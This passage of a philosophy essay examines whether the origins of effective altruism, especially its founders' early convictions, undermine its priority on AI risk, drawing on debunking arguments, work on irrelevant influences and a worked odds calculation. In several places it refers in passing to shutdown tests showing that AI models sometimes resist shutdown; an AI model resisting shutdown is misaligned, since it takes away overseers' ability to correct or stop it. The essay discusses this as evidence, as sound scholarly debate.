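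Sensitivity still demands too much as a general condition on knowledge. You believe that you aren't a handless brain in a vat being fed false experiences, but you would believe this even if you were one. If insensitive beliefs can't be knowledge, you don't know that you aren't such a brain. But if you have hands, it follows that you aren't a handless brain, so it seems that you don't know you have hands either. Nozick avoided this by denying that we always know what follows from things we know. Srinivasan points out that this could give a debunker strange results. The belief that Pharaoh treated the Hebrews badly because slavery is bad could pass the sensitivity test even if the belief that slavery is bad failed it.

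Evolutionary debunkers have a further problem. Most philosophers think that basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. So a true belief about them could not have been false, and on the standard treatment it automatically counts as sensitive. Chappell's remark that nothing else would change if pain stopped being bad draws on the same idea. More specific moral beliefs tend to be sensitive in the ordinary way. For example, if Hitler hadn't been wicked, he would have acted differently, and we would have judged him differently.

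### Beliefs that could easily have been false

A belief is safe if the believer could not easily have gone wrong on the same question, or a similar one, using the same method. Unlike sensitivity, this condition can rule out beliefs in truths that could not have been otherwise. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine someone who works out tips using bad rules that happen to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. That answer could not have been different, but the same rules would give a wrong one on another bill. In another case, Jan uses a computer to check whether numbers are prime, then learns that it was stuck on "prime" for the last ten. All ten were prime, but Jan's beliefs are still undermined, because Jan could easily have typed in 91, which is 7 × 13, and the computer would have shown "prime" for that too.

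Safety also accounts for pills that implant a belief unpredictably, since the taker could easily have ended up with the opposite belief. But learning that a belief was unsafe doesn't always count against it. Suppose a mad scientist planned to put your brain in a vat unless a die landed on six, and it landed on six. You could easily have been wrong about having hands. Learning this gives you no reason to doubt that you have them, because you also learn that the die landed on six.

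Srinivasan thinks that safety is the debunker's best hope, but that applying it tends to beg the question. Suppose a critic says that Srinivasan is a feminist only because of a left-wing education, and would have had other views if her teachers had been different. She can reply that her method is to reflect on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory, and that people with patriarchal beliefs use a worse method. The critic will say that this assumes feminism is right. But the critic's claim that she just believes what she was taught assumes that her reflection has no effect on her beliefs. The two sides have no neutral way to decide which method she is using. The same problem arises when a critic says that effective altruists believe whatever other effective altruists believe, and a defender says that they follow the evidence about AI.

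Clarke-Doane and Baras combine the two conditions in a principle they call modal security, which says that evidence undercuts a belief only if it gives some reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. They use the principle against evolutionary debunkers. Basic moral truths could not easily have been different, and debunkers themselves often say that evolution was bound to give us many of our moral beliefs. If both claims are right, the evolutionary story gives no reason to think that we could easily have been wrong, so it doesn't undercut those beliefs.

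A proposed counterexample involves Aya, who also gets her beliefs about primes from a computer. In every possible world the computer gives her the same answers, and they are all correct. She then learns that it has been generating numbers at random. Her beliefs seem to lose their support, even though neither they nor the facts could have been different. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that a random generator that could never have produced other numbers makes little sense. They add that trusting random numbers to answer arithmetic questions is an unsafe method in general. This second reply depends on choosing a convenient description of Aya's method. They concede that a debunker can do the same with moral beliefs, because some description of the method will always make those beliefs count as unsafe and another will make them count as safe.

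None of these tests completely defines an off-track process, but on any view the Napoleon pill undermines the belief of the person who took it. Since there is no settled rule to appeal to, a critic of the AI priority has to show that the founders' influence resembles the pill closely enough to have the same effect.

### Testing the parts of the AI priority

The claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is contingent, because AI systems might have been easy to control or too limited to do much harm. We can therefore ask whether effective altruists would have believed in the danger even if it had been negligible, and the answer will differ between members. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that when a belief could have been false, evidence that some influence guaranteed we would hold it is a reason to doubt its sensitivity. A strong founder effect would be such an influence.

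A member who has studied the shutdown tests is like the grandmother looking at her grandson. If a member instead relies on friends in the movement who would have reported danger whatever the tests found, that member is like the grandmother relying on the parents' word.

The objection partly applies even to the member who studies the tests. If the risk were negligible because developers will notice such behaviour and fix it long before it can do serious harm, the tests would look exactly as they do now, and the member might still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. So that estimate may not be sensitive, even though the belief that models sometimes resist shutdown is. The same worry applies to estimates that people made before such systems existed, using general arguments about goals and power, since those arguments would have been the same whether or not the risk was negligible. The worry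 is stronger still for the claim that safety work reduces the risk, because that reduction is so hard to measure.

Trust can also be undermined indirectly. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a person who believes a claim because Abe made it, and trusts Abe only because Ben vouched for him. Cas reports that Ben is unreliable. Cas has said nothing against Abe or the claim, but the person no longer has a reason to believe it. Similarly, some effective altruists may take their estimate of AI risk from a researcher they trust because a prominent member of the movement recommended the researcher. They should worry about that member's judgement even if they have never heard the member's views on AI. They can stop worrying once they have checked the researcher's record themselves.

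The disputes about evolutionary debunking also apply to the moral weight of future people. If it is a basic moral truth that future lives count as much as present ones, then it is a necessary truth, and the sensitivity test can't undermine belief in it. But modal security protects this belief less than it protects more ordinary values. Evolution may have made it inevitable that we care about our children, but nothing made it inevitable that anyone would give equal weight to people born a million years from now, and many thoughtful people don't. Clarke-Doane and Baras grant that if the cause of a moral belief could easily have been different, we quickly get a reason to think the belief could have been different too, though how much that should trouble anyone is disputed. On this principle, the founders' biographies could threaten longtermism more than evolutionary explanations do.

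### Debunking in defence of impartial ethics

Some of the best-known defenders of impartial ethics have used debunking arguments themselves, including Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose writing on poverty helped inspire EA. Kahane quotes Singer's suggestion that we may hold our views on abortion, suicide and euthanasia because Christianity dominated our society for two thousand years. This looks much like the critics' claim that effective altruists rank AI highly because of who joined the movement first.

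Singer has also drawn on the work of the psychologist Joshua Greene. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, but disapprove of pushing a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five. Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. They hypothesized that emotional processes drive the refusal to push, while more deliberate reasoning drives the judgement that killing one person to save five is justified. Greene suggested that our ancestors evolved an alarm response to violence at close quarters because they dealt with it for millions of years, but that we have no such response to killing someone by flipping a switch. Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. Both concluded that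 we should distrust deontological intuitions, which forbid certain acts even when they would lead to better results, and that this argument does not undermine consequentialist intuitions.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, apply the strategy to a problem raised by the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that reason supports both pursuing one's own good and promoting everyone's good equally, and could find no way to choose between them. They decide in favour of impartiality. They argue that evolution explains why self-interest seems rational, which casts doubt on whether it is, but that equal concern for strangers gives nobody a reproductive advantage. As Crisp (2025) summarises their view in a paper of the same title, we grasp the impartial principle through a general capacity for reasoning, which has obvious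 survival value.

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) objects that consequentialist intuitions are presumably also products of evolution, so evolutionary history gives no reason to prefer them. Berker thinks Singer and Greene have a better argument, that deontological intuitions respond to a morally irrelevant factor, namely whether a harm is "up close and personal". But the claim that this factor is irrelevant is itself a moral intuition, and once we have it, the brain scans and the evolutionary story add nothing to the argument. A deontologist can also reply with a different intuition, for instance that consequentialists wrongly ignore the separateness of persons.

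Berker doubts the psychology too. Suppose five people are on a wheeled platform, and you can push it out of the trolley's way, but it will then roll downhill and crush a bystander. Berker expects most people to approve, even though pushing the platform starts a new threat that kills someone, much as pushing the stranger does. Whatever people are responding to in the footbridge case, it is probably more complicated than closeness, and once we know what it is we may find that it matters morally. (Greene defended the approach again in 2014, in a paper subtitled *Why Cognitive (Neuro)science Matters for Ethics*.)

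Kahane instead objects that Singer's debunking argument discredits more than Singer wants it to. If it is pointless for a man to count the blades of grass in his backyard, it is no improvement to tell him that his backyard isn't special, so he ought to count all the grass in the world. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for relatives, we can't justify that concern by reasoning that it should extend to everyone. Kahane's *Evolution and impartiality* (2014) applies the objection to the belief that suffering is bad. Either the evolutionary argument discredits that belief too, or whatever saves it will also save partiality. Andes's *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* (2019) also argues that benevolence is open to debunking. Crisp adds that evolution favours concern for oneself and one's kin, so it doesn't directly explain pure egoism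 any more than it explains pure impartiality, although Crisp now finds egoism somewhat easier to doubt than before.

An effective altruist who accepts Singer's strategy can't consistently dismiss the argument from origins as a fallacy. Anyone who gives no weight to our partiality towards our own families because of how we acquired it accepts that a bad origin can remove a belief's support. That person can still deny that the founders' convictions explain the focus on AI risk, or that those convictions were off track, but either denial needs evidence. Many effective altruists don't depend on Singer's strategy. Some reached impartiality by other arguments, and some prioritise AI risk because they fear for people alive today.

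Rejecting the strategy for Berker's reasons doesn't rule out the argument from origins either. Berker objects that we can't call a moral intuition an unreliable shortcut unless we already know something about the moral truth. This objection doesn't apply to the chance of an AI catastrophe, which is an empirical matter, because we can learn which forecasting methods are unreliable by testing them on questions whose answers we already know. It does protect the belief that future people have moral weight. A critic can't call the source of that belief unreliable without first explaining what it gets wrong about morality, and that explanation would make the argument about the source unnecessary.

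## The view that origins matter when they give independent evidence of error

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) recounts the case of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose to do his graduate work at Oxford rather than Harvard, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what their words mean ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which hold because of how the world is ("some bachelors own dogs"). Those who had studied at Harvard, where the distinction's most famous critic, W. V. Quine, taught, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. So in some sense Cohen accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.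 This disturbed him, but he didn't think we normally count such beliefs as irrational, and he ended up suggesting that we set these "morose meanderings" aside.

Cohen's case is closer to an effective altruist's than the Napoleon pill case is, because nobody drugged or hypnotised him. Every belief has some cause that doesn't bear on its truth. If such causes always undermined beliefs, we would have to give up nearly everything we think, and if they never did, we could ignore having taken the pill. Vavova defends a middle position, on which we should change our confidence in a belief when learning about an irrelevant influence on it gives us independent evidence that we have made a mistake.

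### Why Cohen can't just call himself lucky

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people in Cohen's position could consider themselves lucky to have studied where they did. If Cohen has good reasons for accepting the distinction, he still has them after noticing the pattern, and his education helped him appreciate them.

Vavova answers with a thought experiment. You watch a video in a psychology lab and then read some data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. You know nothing about the subject, you find the evidence that they do overwhelming, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters email you that half of the participants saw a video with subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. They can't tell you which video you saw.

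It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have seen the clean video. Yet the experimenter can reasonably dismiss the thought that somebody has primed her too. She might have been primed, just as she might be a brain in a vat, but she has no evidence of it, while you have evidence that puts the chance that you were primed at about 50%. Much of Vavova's case depends on this difference between errors that are merely possible and errors we have some reason to think probable.

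### Whether the real problem is disagreement

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that explaining why we believe something sometimes gives our grounds as well as a cause. White believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps to cause the belief and is also a good reason for it. Cohen's years at Oxford aren't a good reason for his belief, but White doubts that they are what should bother Cohen. He thinks discoveries like Cohen's get their force from something else, usually disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because many intelligent philosophers who know the arguments think he is wrong.

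White tests this by imagining that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to believe they would reject the distinction if it had any. Cohen still seems to have something to worry about, although nobody disagrees with him. White accepts this but still thinks disagreement explains the worry. Perhaps clever and articulate professors can make a strong case even for a false view, so their students would probably believe whatever they taught. The imaginary students then matter as evidence of what thoughtful people would conclude from the same material.

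Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a similar view, the Disagreement Hypothesis, against two problems. First, some of these cases don't seem to involve any disagreement. Second, if disagreement alone explains the worry, it is unclear why it should matter to Cohen that Oxford shaped his opinion. Mogensen thinks the hypothesis can accommodate both. In reply to the first, he distinguishes disagreement that is merely possible from disagreement that is "arbitrarily absent", as it is in the case of the missing Harvard students.

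Vavova agrees that disagreement that is absent for arbitrary reasons can be evidence of error, but not that disagreement is the whole problem. If a dictator has brainwashed an entire population, nobody dissents, but that shouldn't reassure a citizen who learns of the brainwashing. Even if every worrying influence came with some possible disagreement, this would show only that the two go together. Vavova treats worrying influences and disagreement as two kinds of evidence of error, either of which can alert us to the other.

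If White is right, critics of effective altruism's focus on AI risk gain nothing by discussing the movement's founders, and should instead look for informed people who reject that focus. If Vavova is right, the history could matter even if every informed person accepted the focus, because the founders might have influenced all of them. Vavova's view seems more plausible. When we learn that ten witnesses all heard a story from the same person, we trust their agreement less, even if no other witness contradicts them.

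### Failing to meet one's own standards

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thinks Cohen's case is underdescribed and that whether Cohen should lower his confidence depends on how Oxford influenced him.

Suppose Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at both places break them by trusting local experts too much. Harvard students accept arguments from Quine that they would find faulty coming from anyone else, and Oxford students do the same for P. F. Strawson, who defended the distinction. If Cohen learns this, he should become less confident, because he now has evidence that he reasoned in a way he himself considers bad.

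Elga compares him to a pilot who has calculated that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that the plane is flying high enough to cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Hypoxia impairs judgement, often without any warning, and can even make people feel more confident. The pilot should trust the calculation less, even if it happens to be flawless. (Elga suggests that the American Philosophical Association should issue the same warning to new graduate students.)

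Suppose instead that the two universities teach different basic standards, and that the students at each apply them perfectly. Elga thinks Cohen can keep his belief in this case. Cohen might worry that at most one university can be right, so he had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified view, and he has no independent reason to think he was lucky. Elga replies that the argument for general scepticism relies on the same last step. Some sets of beliefs are coherent but unjustified, and none of us has an independent reason to think our own isn't one of them. If we can answer the general sceptic, the same answer will work for Cohen.

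But Cohen's protest goes beyond the general sceptic's claim that we could be wrong. He can use the two universities to estimate how likely he was to go wrong, which makes his case look like the one with the email about the videos.

Elga's best reply is a story about twins, Jack and Jill. When they were babies, their parents tossed a coin and gave Jill a treatment that makes arguments for God seem more persuasive, and Jack one that makes them seem less so. Jill has now seen footage of this. Elga argues that she must be able to learn about the treatment and still reach some view about God, knowing that her view is partly the result of the coin toss. Otherwise no reasonable person could ever discover such a thing about themselves. That seems right about Jill, but only because Elga stipulates that the treatments also affect how the twins respond to evidence of the treatments, which leaves Jill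 with no unaffected judgement to rely on. Few student societies influence their members so thoroughly, and an effective altruist can usually doubt one estimate while relying on most of their other beliefs.

### When the evidence permits more than one answer

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, offers a different reason not to worry, based on permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence can sometimes rationally reach different conclusions. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that everyone on the losing side is irrational. It is also hard to believe that a rational person must see some exact number of black ravens, such as 28, before concluding that all ravens are black. Schoenfield's explanation is that people can have different but equally reasonable standards for weighing evidence.

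Suppose you solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a reason-distorting drug in your coffee. You should clearly doubt your answer. Schoenfield considers two explanations of why:

- Rational Independence: setting aside your reasoning about the problem, there is a significant chance that your answer is irrational.
- Truth Independence: setting aside your reasoning about the problem, there is a significant chance that your answer is false.

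The two principles have the same implication in the drug case, but different implications when the evidence permits more than one answer. Suppose that your religious community gave you standards on which it is rational to believe in God, that another upbringing would have given you standards on which it is rational not to, and that both sets are reasonable. You would have had a rational belief with either upbringing, so Rational Independence gives you no reason to change yours. Truth Independence does, because before you considered the question you had no reason to expect your community to be right.

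Schoenfield rejects Truth Independence because it would also require a perfectly rational hermit, working through the arguments alone in a cave, to give up a belief that no community, drug or school has influenced. If the hermit knows that the evidence permits either answer and sets aside the reasoning that led to one of them, nothing is left to suggest that this answer is true. A permissivist has to say that this requirement is too demanding.

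The argument does not help believers who have broken their own standards, and Vavova points out that evidence of an irrelevant influence can be evidence of exactly that. For this reason, Schoenfield is less sure about Cohen than about the religious believer. Standards that we acquire as children shape most of what we later believe, so they are unlikely to conflict with those later beliefs. A graduate student already has a way of weighing evidence, and may pick up a belief at university that conflicts with it without noticing. Most effective altruists presumably encountered the movement as adults, which makes their situation more like Cohen's.

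The defence also lets you keep your belief only if you accept that people who reject it are just as rational. The enormous spread of estimates among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report might be a case of permissible disagreement. But an effective altruist who says so can't also say that the sceptics among the reviewers reasoned badly. They may also find it awkward to urge others to move their donations based on an estimate that they could rationally have put a thousand times lower. Simpson (2017) argues in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* that Schoenfield's appeal to standards doesn't remove the arbitrariness that critics see in permissivism.

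Schoenfield's view also applies to people who haven't yet joined an EA group. Suppose you have no opinion about the analytic/synthetic distinction, and then you are admitted to Oxford, where you know you will rationally come to accept it. You would be crazy to accept it on the spot. Schoenfield's explanation is that you should defer to your better-informed future self only if that person will weigh evidence as you do now. Similarly, a student may know that most people who spend a year in an EA group come out worried about AI. This gives the student some reason to start worrying now if those people became worried by learning facts about AI systems, but not if they came to weigh speculative arguments differently.

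### Vavova's principle

Vavova's version of the middle position is the principle that when you have good, independent reason to suspect that you are mistaken about a claim, you must adjust your confidence in it accordingly, as far as you can. "Mistaken" covers being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as believing something false. "Independent" means that the reason can't rely on the claim itself or on your arguments and evidence for it. So you can't reply that pet therapy works and that you must therefore have seen the clean video. Vavova admits that the principle needs a fuller account of what counts as independent.

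The principle doesn't specify how far to revise, or even in which direction, because that depends on the details. It also differs from a stricter principle, on which you must lower your confidence unless you have independent reason to think that you are *not* mistaken. White suspects that worries like Cohen's rely on the stricter principle, and thinks it leads to general scepticism. Vavova agrees that it leads to scepticism, and rejects it. Suppose that everything Cohen believes rested on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have no way to assess his own reliability. The stricter principle would then require him to lower his confidence in all of his beliefs, whereas Vavova's would not require him to revise any of them.

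Vavova applies the principle to several versions of Cohen's story. In one, each university has hired a chef, and one chef sprinkles the food with antidepressants that can cause fixed false beliefs. Cohen doesn't know which university got that chef, so he should lose confidence. In another, Cohen has evidence that students tend to follow charismatic teachers, that Quine was charismatic, and that the leading Oxford philosopher, A. J. Ayer, was a bore. Charisma would explain Harvard's consensus better than Oxford's, so Cohen could keep his belief.

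Cohen's actual situation is less clear, but Vavova thinks he should probably revise his belief. He considered the two universities equally good before he chose between them, and he still did after studying at Oxford. If there is a fact about the distinction, then one of two equally good universities is leading its students into error, and he has no independent reason to think it is Harvard.

### A student who went into the wrong room

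A first-year student might set out to join the debating society, walk into the wrong room and sit through a talk on effective altruism. She stays for the free pizza and keeps going back. Four years later, she thinks that reducing risks from AI should be a priority. A friend with similar abilities, who found the right room and joined the debating society, thinks that the worry about AI is overblown. The student realises that she would probably agree with her friend if she had found the right room too.

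The door sign has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so it is an irrelevant influence on the student's belief. Under Vavova's principle, that alone doesn't require her to revise the belief. She has to put aside her view that AI risk is a priority, along with the arguments for it, and ask whether anything else she knows suggests that she has made a mistake.

Suppose that the debaters have studied the same arguments and evidence about AI as the effective altruists. Nearly all of the effective altruists find them convincing, but almost none of the debaters do. Suppose also that the student has always thought the two societies attract equally sensible people and teach them to think equally well. She is then in Cohen's position and should become less confident.

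Her friend, though, has probably never read the arguments. Cohen's case is puzzling because both universities had the same material, whereas the student may have seen material in the wrong room that her friend hasn't. If she knows about the shutdown tests and her friend doesn't, her friend's doubts are weak evidence that she is wrong. She would learn more from people who studied the subject somewhere else, if she can find any outside the movement's influence.

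She can also check for the failing that Elga describes. She may be unwilling to trust an economist's ten-year forecast without asking how the economist's earlier forecasts turned out, yet have written down a speaker's 10% estimate of the risk from AI without asking about the speaker's record. If so, she has broken her own rule, and she should doubt the estimate for the same reason that the pilot doubts the fuel calculation. It might help her to imagine hearing the same number at the debating society. If the group instead changed her rules, for example by persuading her that unlikely disasters deserve more attention than she used to give them, Elga would see no special reason for doubt. Schoenfield would advise more caution, because the student was already an adult and the new rule may conflict with older ones that she still accepts.

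It is easy to think that the accident itself makes her belief worse. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that learning that a belief is due to one's upbringing can by itself slightly reduce its justification, and the same might be true of walking through the wrong door. But in one respect the accident is reassuring. A student who looks for an AI safety group in the first week of term may have been ready to believe in the danger already. This student wasn't looking for anything of the kind. If people who join by accident become convinced about as often as people who join on purpose, the movement's views are harder to explain as the result of attracting people who already held them. (They could still be the result of wanting to agree with one's friends.)

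### Origins that support a belief

Finding out where a belief came from can also strengthen it. In another version of McBrayer's story about the fuel gauge, a sceptical friend examines the car and finds that the gauge is accurate. The driver already believed that the tank was full and now has better evidence for it. Similarly, if the student traces the 10% estimate back to a group of forecasters and finds that events they called 10% likely have happened about 10% of the time, she has more reason to trust the estimate.

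The difficulty is deciding which track record to check. McBrayer illustrates this with a mental mechanism that some psychologists have proposed as a source of religious belief. It makes people quick to suspect that somebody is there when they hear a rustle in the bushes. The mechanism seems reliable if we count all the times it has alerted people to other humans, but very unreliable if we count only the times it has led them to believe in fairies, goblins and trolls. Either track record could be the relevant one for judging beliefs about gods.

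The same problem arises for the people who first worried about AI. If some of them predicted, before anyone could test for it, that AI systems would resist shutdown, that counts in their favour, but it is better evidence that they understand how such systems behave than that they can estimate the chance of human extinction, for which nobody has a track record. A critic will want to count their failed predictions about any technology, while a defender will want to count only their predictions about how models behave. Since the choice of which predictions to count can determine the answer, it is best to make it before looking at the results.

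Evidence of either kind matters less to people who know the subject well. McBrayer imagines that the person who swallowed the pill about Waterloo is a historian who has studied the Napoleonic wars and walked the battlefield. The historian can more or less ignore the pill. Someone without that knowledge can't ignore it, but can look up who won and regain the belief within seconds. A member who doubts the AI priority can't resolve the doubt that quickly, though reading the published case is a start.

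### How large the discount should be

The student can use the formula for combining odds to work out how much a genealogy should matter. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that she starts with odds of 1:9 (a probability of 10%) that the danger from advanced AI is serious. She judges that the arguments she has read are three times as likely to look this good if the danger is serious as if it is not, so she multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio of 3. She also judges that the movement's endorsement is four times as likely if the danger is serious, so she multiplies by 4. Then she learns about the founders and reduces the 4 to 1.2.

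| What the student takes into account | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting view | 1:9 | 10% |
| The arguments (× 3) | 3:9 | 25% |
| The arguments and the endorsement at face value (× 3 × 4) | 12:9 | 57% |
| The arguments and the discounted endorsement (× 3 × 1.2) | 3.6:9 | 29% |

Her confidence falls by half, from about 57% to about 29%. Even if the founders' convictions completely explain the endorsement, her confidence can't fall below the 25% that the arguments alone support, because a worthless endorsement has a ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. To push her below 25%, a critic would need to show that the movement is more likely to endorse such claims when they are false, as in the example of the gauge with the badly fitted float.

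A simple model shows what a ratio of 1.2 would mean. Suppose that if the founders had held no prior views, the movement would have had an 80% chance of endorsing the claim if it was true and a 20% chance if it was false, which gives the original ratio of 4. Suppose also that there is some chance the founders' convictions led it to endorse the claim whether or not it was true. The ratio falls to 1.2 when that chance is roughly three in four. Even a one-in-four chance lowers the ratio to about 2.1 and the student's confidence to about 41%, halfway to the floor. Critics therefore don't have to prove that the founders determined the endorsement, because a reasonable suspicion that they did already makes it much weaker evidence than it appears.

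The discount applies only to people who counted the endorsement as evidence. McBrayer makes this point about an argument that belief in gods would be widespread whether or not gods existed. If that is right, the popularity of religion is no evidence for it, but hardly any believers defend religion by citing its popularity. A member who never gave weight to what other effective altruists think was at 25% all along, so the discount doesn't change their position.

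The floor of 25% also assumes that the student judged the arguments well. If she read them among friends who already agreed with them, her factor of 3 may be partly due to the group's influence. If she decides that 1.5 is more realistic, then with the endorsement at 1.2 her confidence is about 17%. She now has a reason to doubt her own assessment, as the pilot did, as well as other people's. The best remedy is to read the arguments again with somebody who finds them weak.

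### What the discount changes

Halving her confidence may not change what the student should do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 17.5% if the danger is serious and close to zero if it isn't. Then lowering her confidence from 57% to 29% lowers her estimate of the overall risk from 10% to 5%. Suppose also that the value of work on AI is proportional to the risk, and that at 10% it looked five times as valuable to her as the next best option. At 5% it is still two and a half times as valuable. The other option becomes better only if the risk is below 2%.

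With these numbers, AI stays in first place even if she ignores the endorsement entirely, because a confidence of 25% implies a risk of about 4.4%. For the risk to fall below 2%, where AI would lose first place, her confidence that the danger is serious would have to fall to about 11%, which is nearly where she started. A critic would therefore have to discredit almost everything she has learned from the arguments too. If AI had been only one and a half times as valuable as the next option, it would have lost first place once the risk fell below 6.7%, and the discount on the endorsement would have been enough to cause that.

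The discount matters more to a fund that divides its money than to a person choosing a career, who usually has to pick one option and will make the same choice as long as that option remains the best. Suppose that every doubling of spending on a cause does the same amount of extra good, and that a doubling for AI does five times as much good as a doubling for the alternative. The best split is then five to one, with 83% of the money going to AI. If the discount cuts the advantage to two and a half, AI's share falls to 71%, even though it remains the top priority.

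The value of work on AI may not be proportional to the risk. If the risk is low because developers would fix the problems anyway, extra work may achieve even less than a proportional estimate would imply. The student should also ask where she got the figure of five. If it came from the same people who gave her the risk estimate, their history is a reason to check it too. If she then decides it should be two and a half, AI loses first place when the risk is below 4%, instead of below 2%, and her estimate of 5% is only just high enough to keep AI first.

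## Whether a few founders' convictions produced the priority

How much the student should discount the movement's endorsement depends on what the first effective altruists believed about AI, when they began to believe it, and how others came to agree. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that AI and existential risk were central to EA from the start, and that most outsiders missed this because the movement's publicity was about poverty.

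Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading what effective altruists posted online, without joining in. The paper draws on 4,836 texts from a database of more than 12,000, including blog posts, tax forms, grant announcements and old web pages from internet archives. About a quarter of the 4,836 came from the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site; LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking; and Felicifia, a utilitarian forum defunct since 2014. Gleiberman interviewed nobody, reasoning that members would probably be less candid in an interview than with each other because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches them on how to talk to outsiders.

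Gleiberman's method is a sensible way to find out what leaders were saying in 2007, and probably better than asking them now. It is less useful for finding out how many members agreed, because Gleiberman prioritized posts by leaders and core members and posts about how to present EA.

### What the early members were writing

Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members originally pledged at least a tenth of their income to fighting poverty, and later the Centre for Effective Altruism. He met Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea of existential risk, when both arrived in Oxford in 2003. Ord has written that Bostrom probably introduced him to the idea the day they met. They were working together by 2004. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he came up with Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped create its first logo.

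Ord credits Jason Matheny with introducing him to the public health metrics that make it possible to compare charities. By 2006 Matheny was also arguing that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way for donors to save lives. In 2007 Carl Shulman, who became one of the movement's most influential thinkers, set out an agenda on the forum Felicifia that Gleiberman calls virtually identical to today's longtermist agenda. Ord launched the first, informal version of Giving What We Can there that year.

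Nick Beckstead helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010 and talked to journalists about global poverty. He was already writing about Bostrom's ideas. His 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, became a founding text of longtermism.

The most candid statement comes from a 2011 exchange on Felicifia. A leader of Giving What We Can, posting as "utilitymonster", told a high-school student that the group's "hardcore members" were heavily interested in existential risk, and guessed that 10–15% of its general membership was too. The student had noticed that the careers organisation that became 80,000 Hours always talked about lives saved. Utilitymonster thought this was exactly right, and that the organisation should talk about lives saved in public, let committed members hear about existential risk, and direct resources to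 it if an excellent opportunity came up.

These items make it hard to believe that effective altruists discovered existential risk only after years of working on poverty. They are weaker evidence about AI, because several concern existential risk in general, which includes pandemics and nuclear war, or transhumanism, the project of using technology to enhance human beings. Somebody could have accepted Bostrom's framework in 2004 and decided much later that AI was the largest risk. Somebody could also have worked with Bostrom without agreeing with him. And if utilitymonster's guess was roughly right, at least 85% of the members of Giving What We Can were not heavily interested in existential risk in 2011. The founders' convictions can't explain the movement's present views unless those convictions somehow spread to other people.

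### The account in which poverty came first

In the more familiar history, a movement of frugal donors to malaria charities reasoned its way to a conclusion it had not expected. William MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, has told his own story this way. He says that the thought of helping unknown future people "initially left me cold" but that the arguments eventually persuaded him.

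Gleiberman found MacAskill listing existential risk as a cause area in forum posts from 2010 to 2012. In one, he wrote approvingly that new members tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and are often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. He therefore knew by 2012 that the movement's arguments tended to lead people to take up existential risk as a cause. His account of himself could still be true, since people can respect an argument for years before they act on it.

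The familiar history fits GiveWell better. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007 to recommend charities with proven results, and they did not start a project to look at unproven ones until 2011. That project became Open Philanthropy, which made AI a priority in 2016. Karnofsky has said his views about AI are "very far from where I expected to end up". Open Philanthropy became the movement's main funder, so the people who directed most of the money seem to have begun with a preference for measurable results, which is close to the opposite of the bias that critics attribute to the founders.

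A reader on the EA Forum replied to Gleiberman that the ambiguity is inherent in the idea of doing as much good as possible with limited resources. If you assume that nobody can predictably influence the far future, you fund malaria nets. If you assume that we can influence it, that the far future matters most, and that reducing extinction risk is the best way to improve it, you fund AI safety. On this view, the two versions of the movement come from applying one principle under different assumptions, and nobody needed a strategy to produce them.

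That explains why both causes share one name, but some people clearly had a strategy. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of EA mattered only because it raised visibility and eventually drew people into "the actual plot". Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports charities working on AI risk, wrote that their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public-facing spaces. Other members objected. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan urged effective altruists to name whichever cause they really thought best. Gleiberman, though critical, does not doubt that the people involved sincerely believe they are doing good.

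Misleading publicity weakens the argument that effective altruists repeatedly arrive at AI through careful comparison, because some of the people who set up the comparison already favoured existential risk. It is not evidence for or against the claim that AI is dangerous. Sam Hilton, a former organiser of EA groups, reported hearing from newcomers who suspected that the movement had known its answer all along and was only pretending to be open to theirs.

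The dates don't settle whether the comparison or the conclusion came first. Matheny seems to have used cost-effectiveness to think about both health charities and extinction, so for him the two may have developed together. The Singularity Institute, a small research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, is a worse case, because its project seems to have come first and the calculation seems to have been a way to raise money for it. According to Gleiberman, transhumanists including the institute were already claiming in 2002 that their projects would save or improve the most lives per dollar. The institute's project at the time was to build a superintelligence.

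### How a founder's conviction spreads

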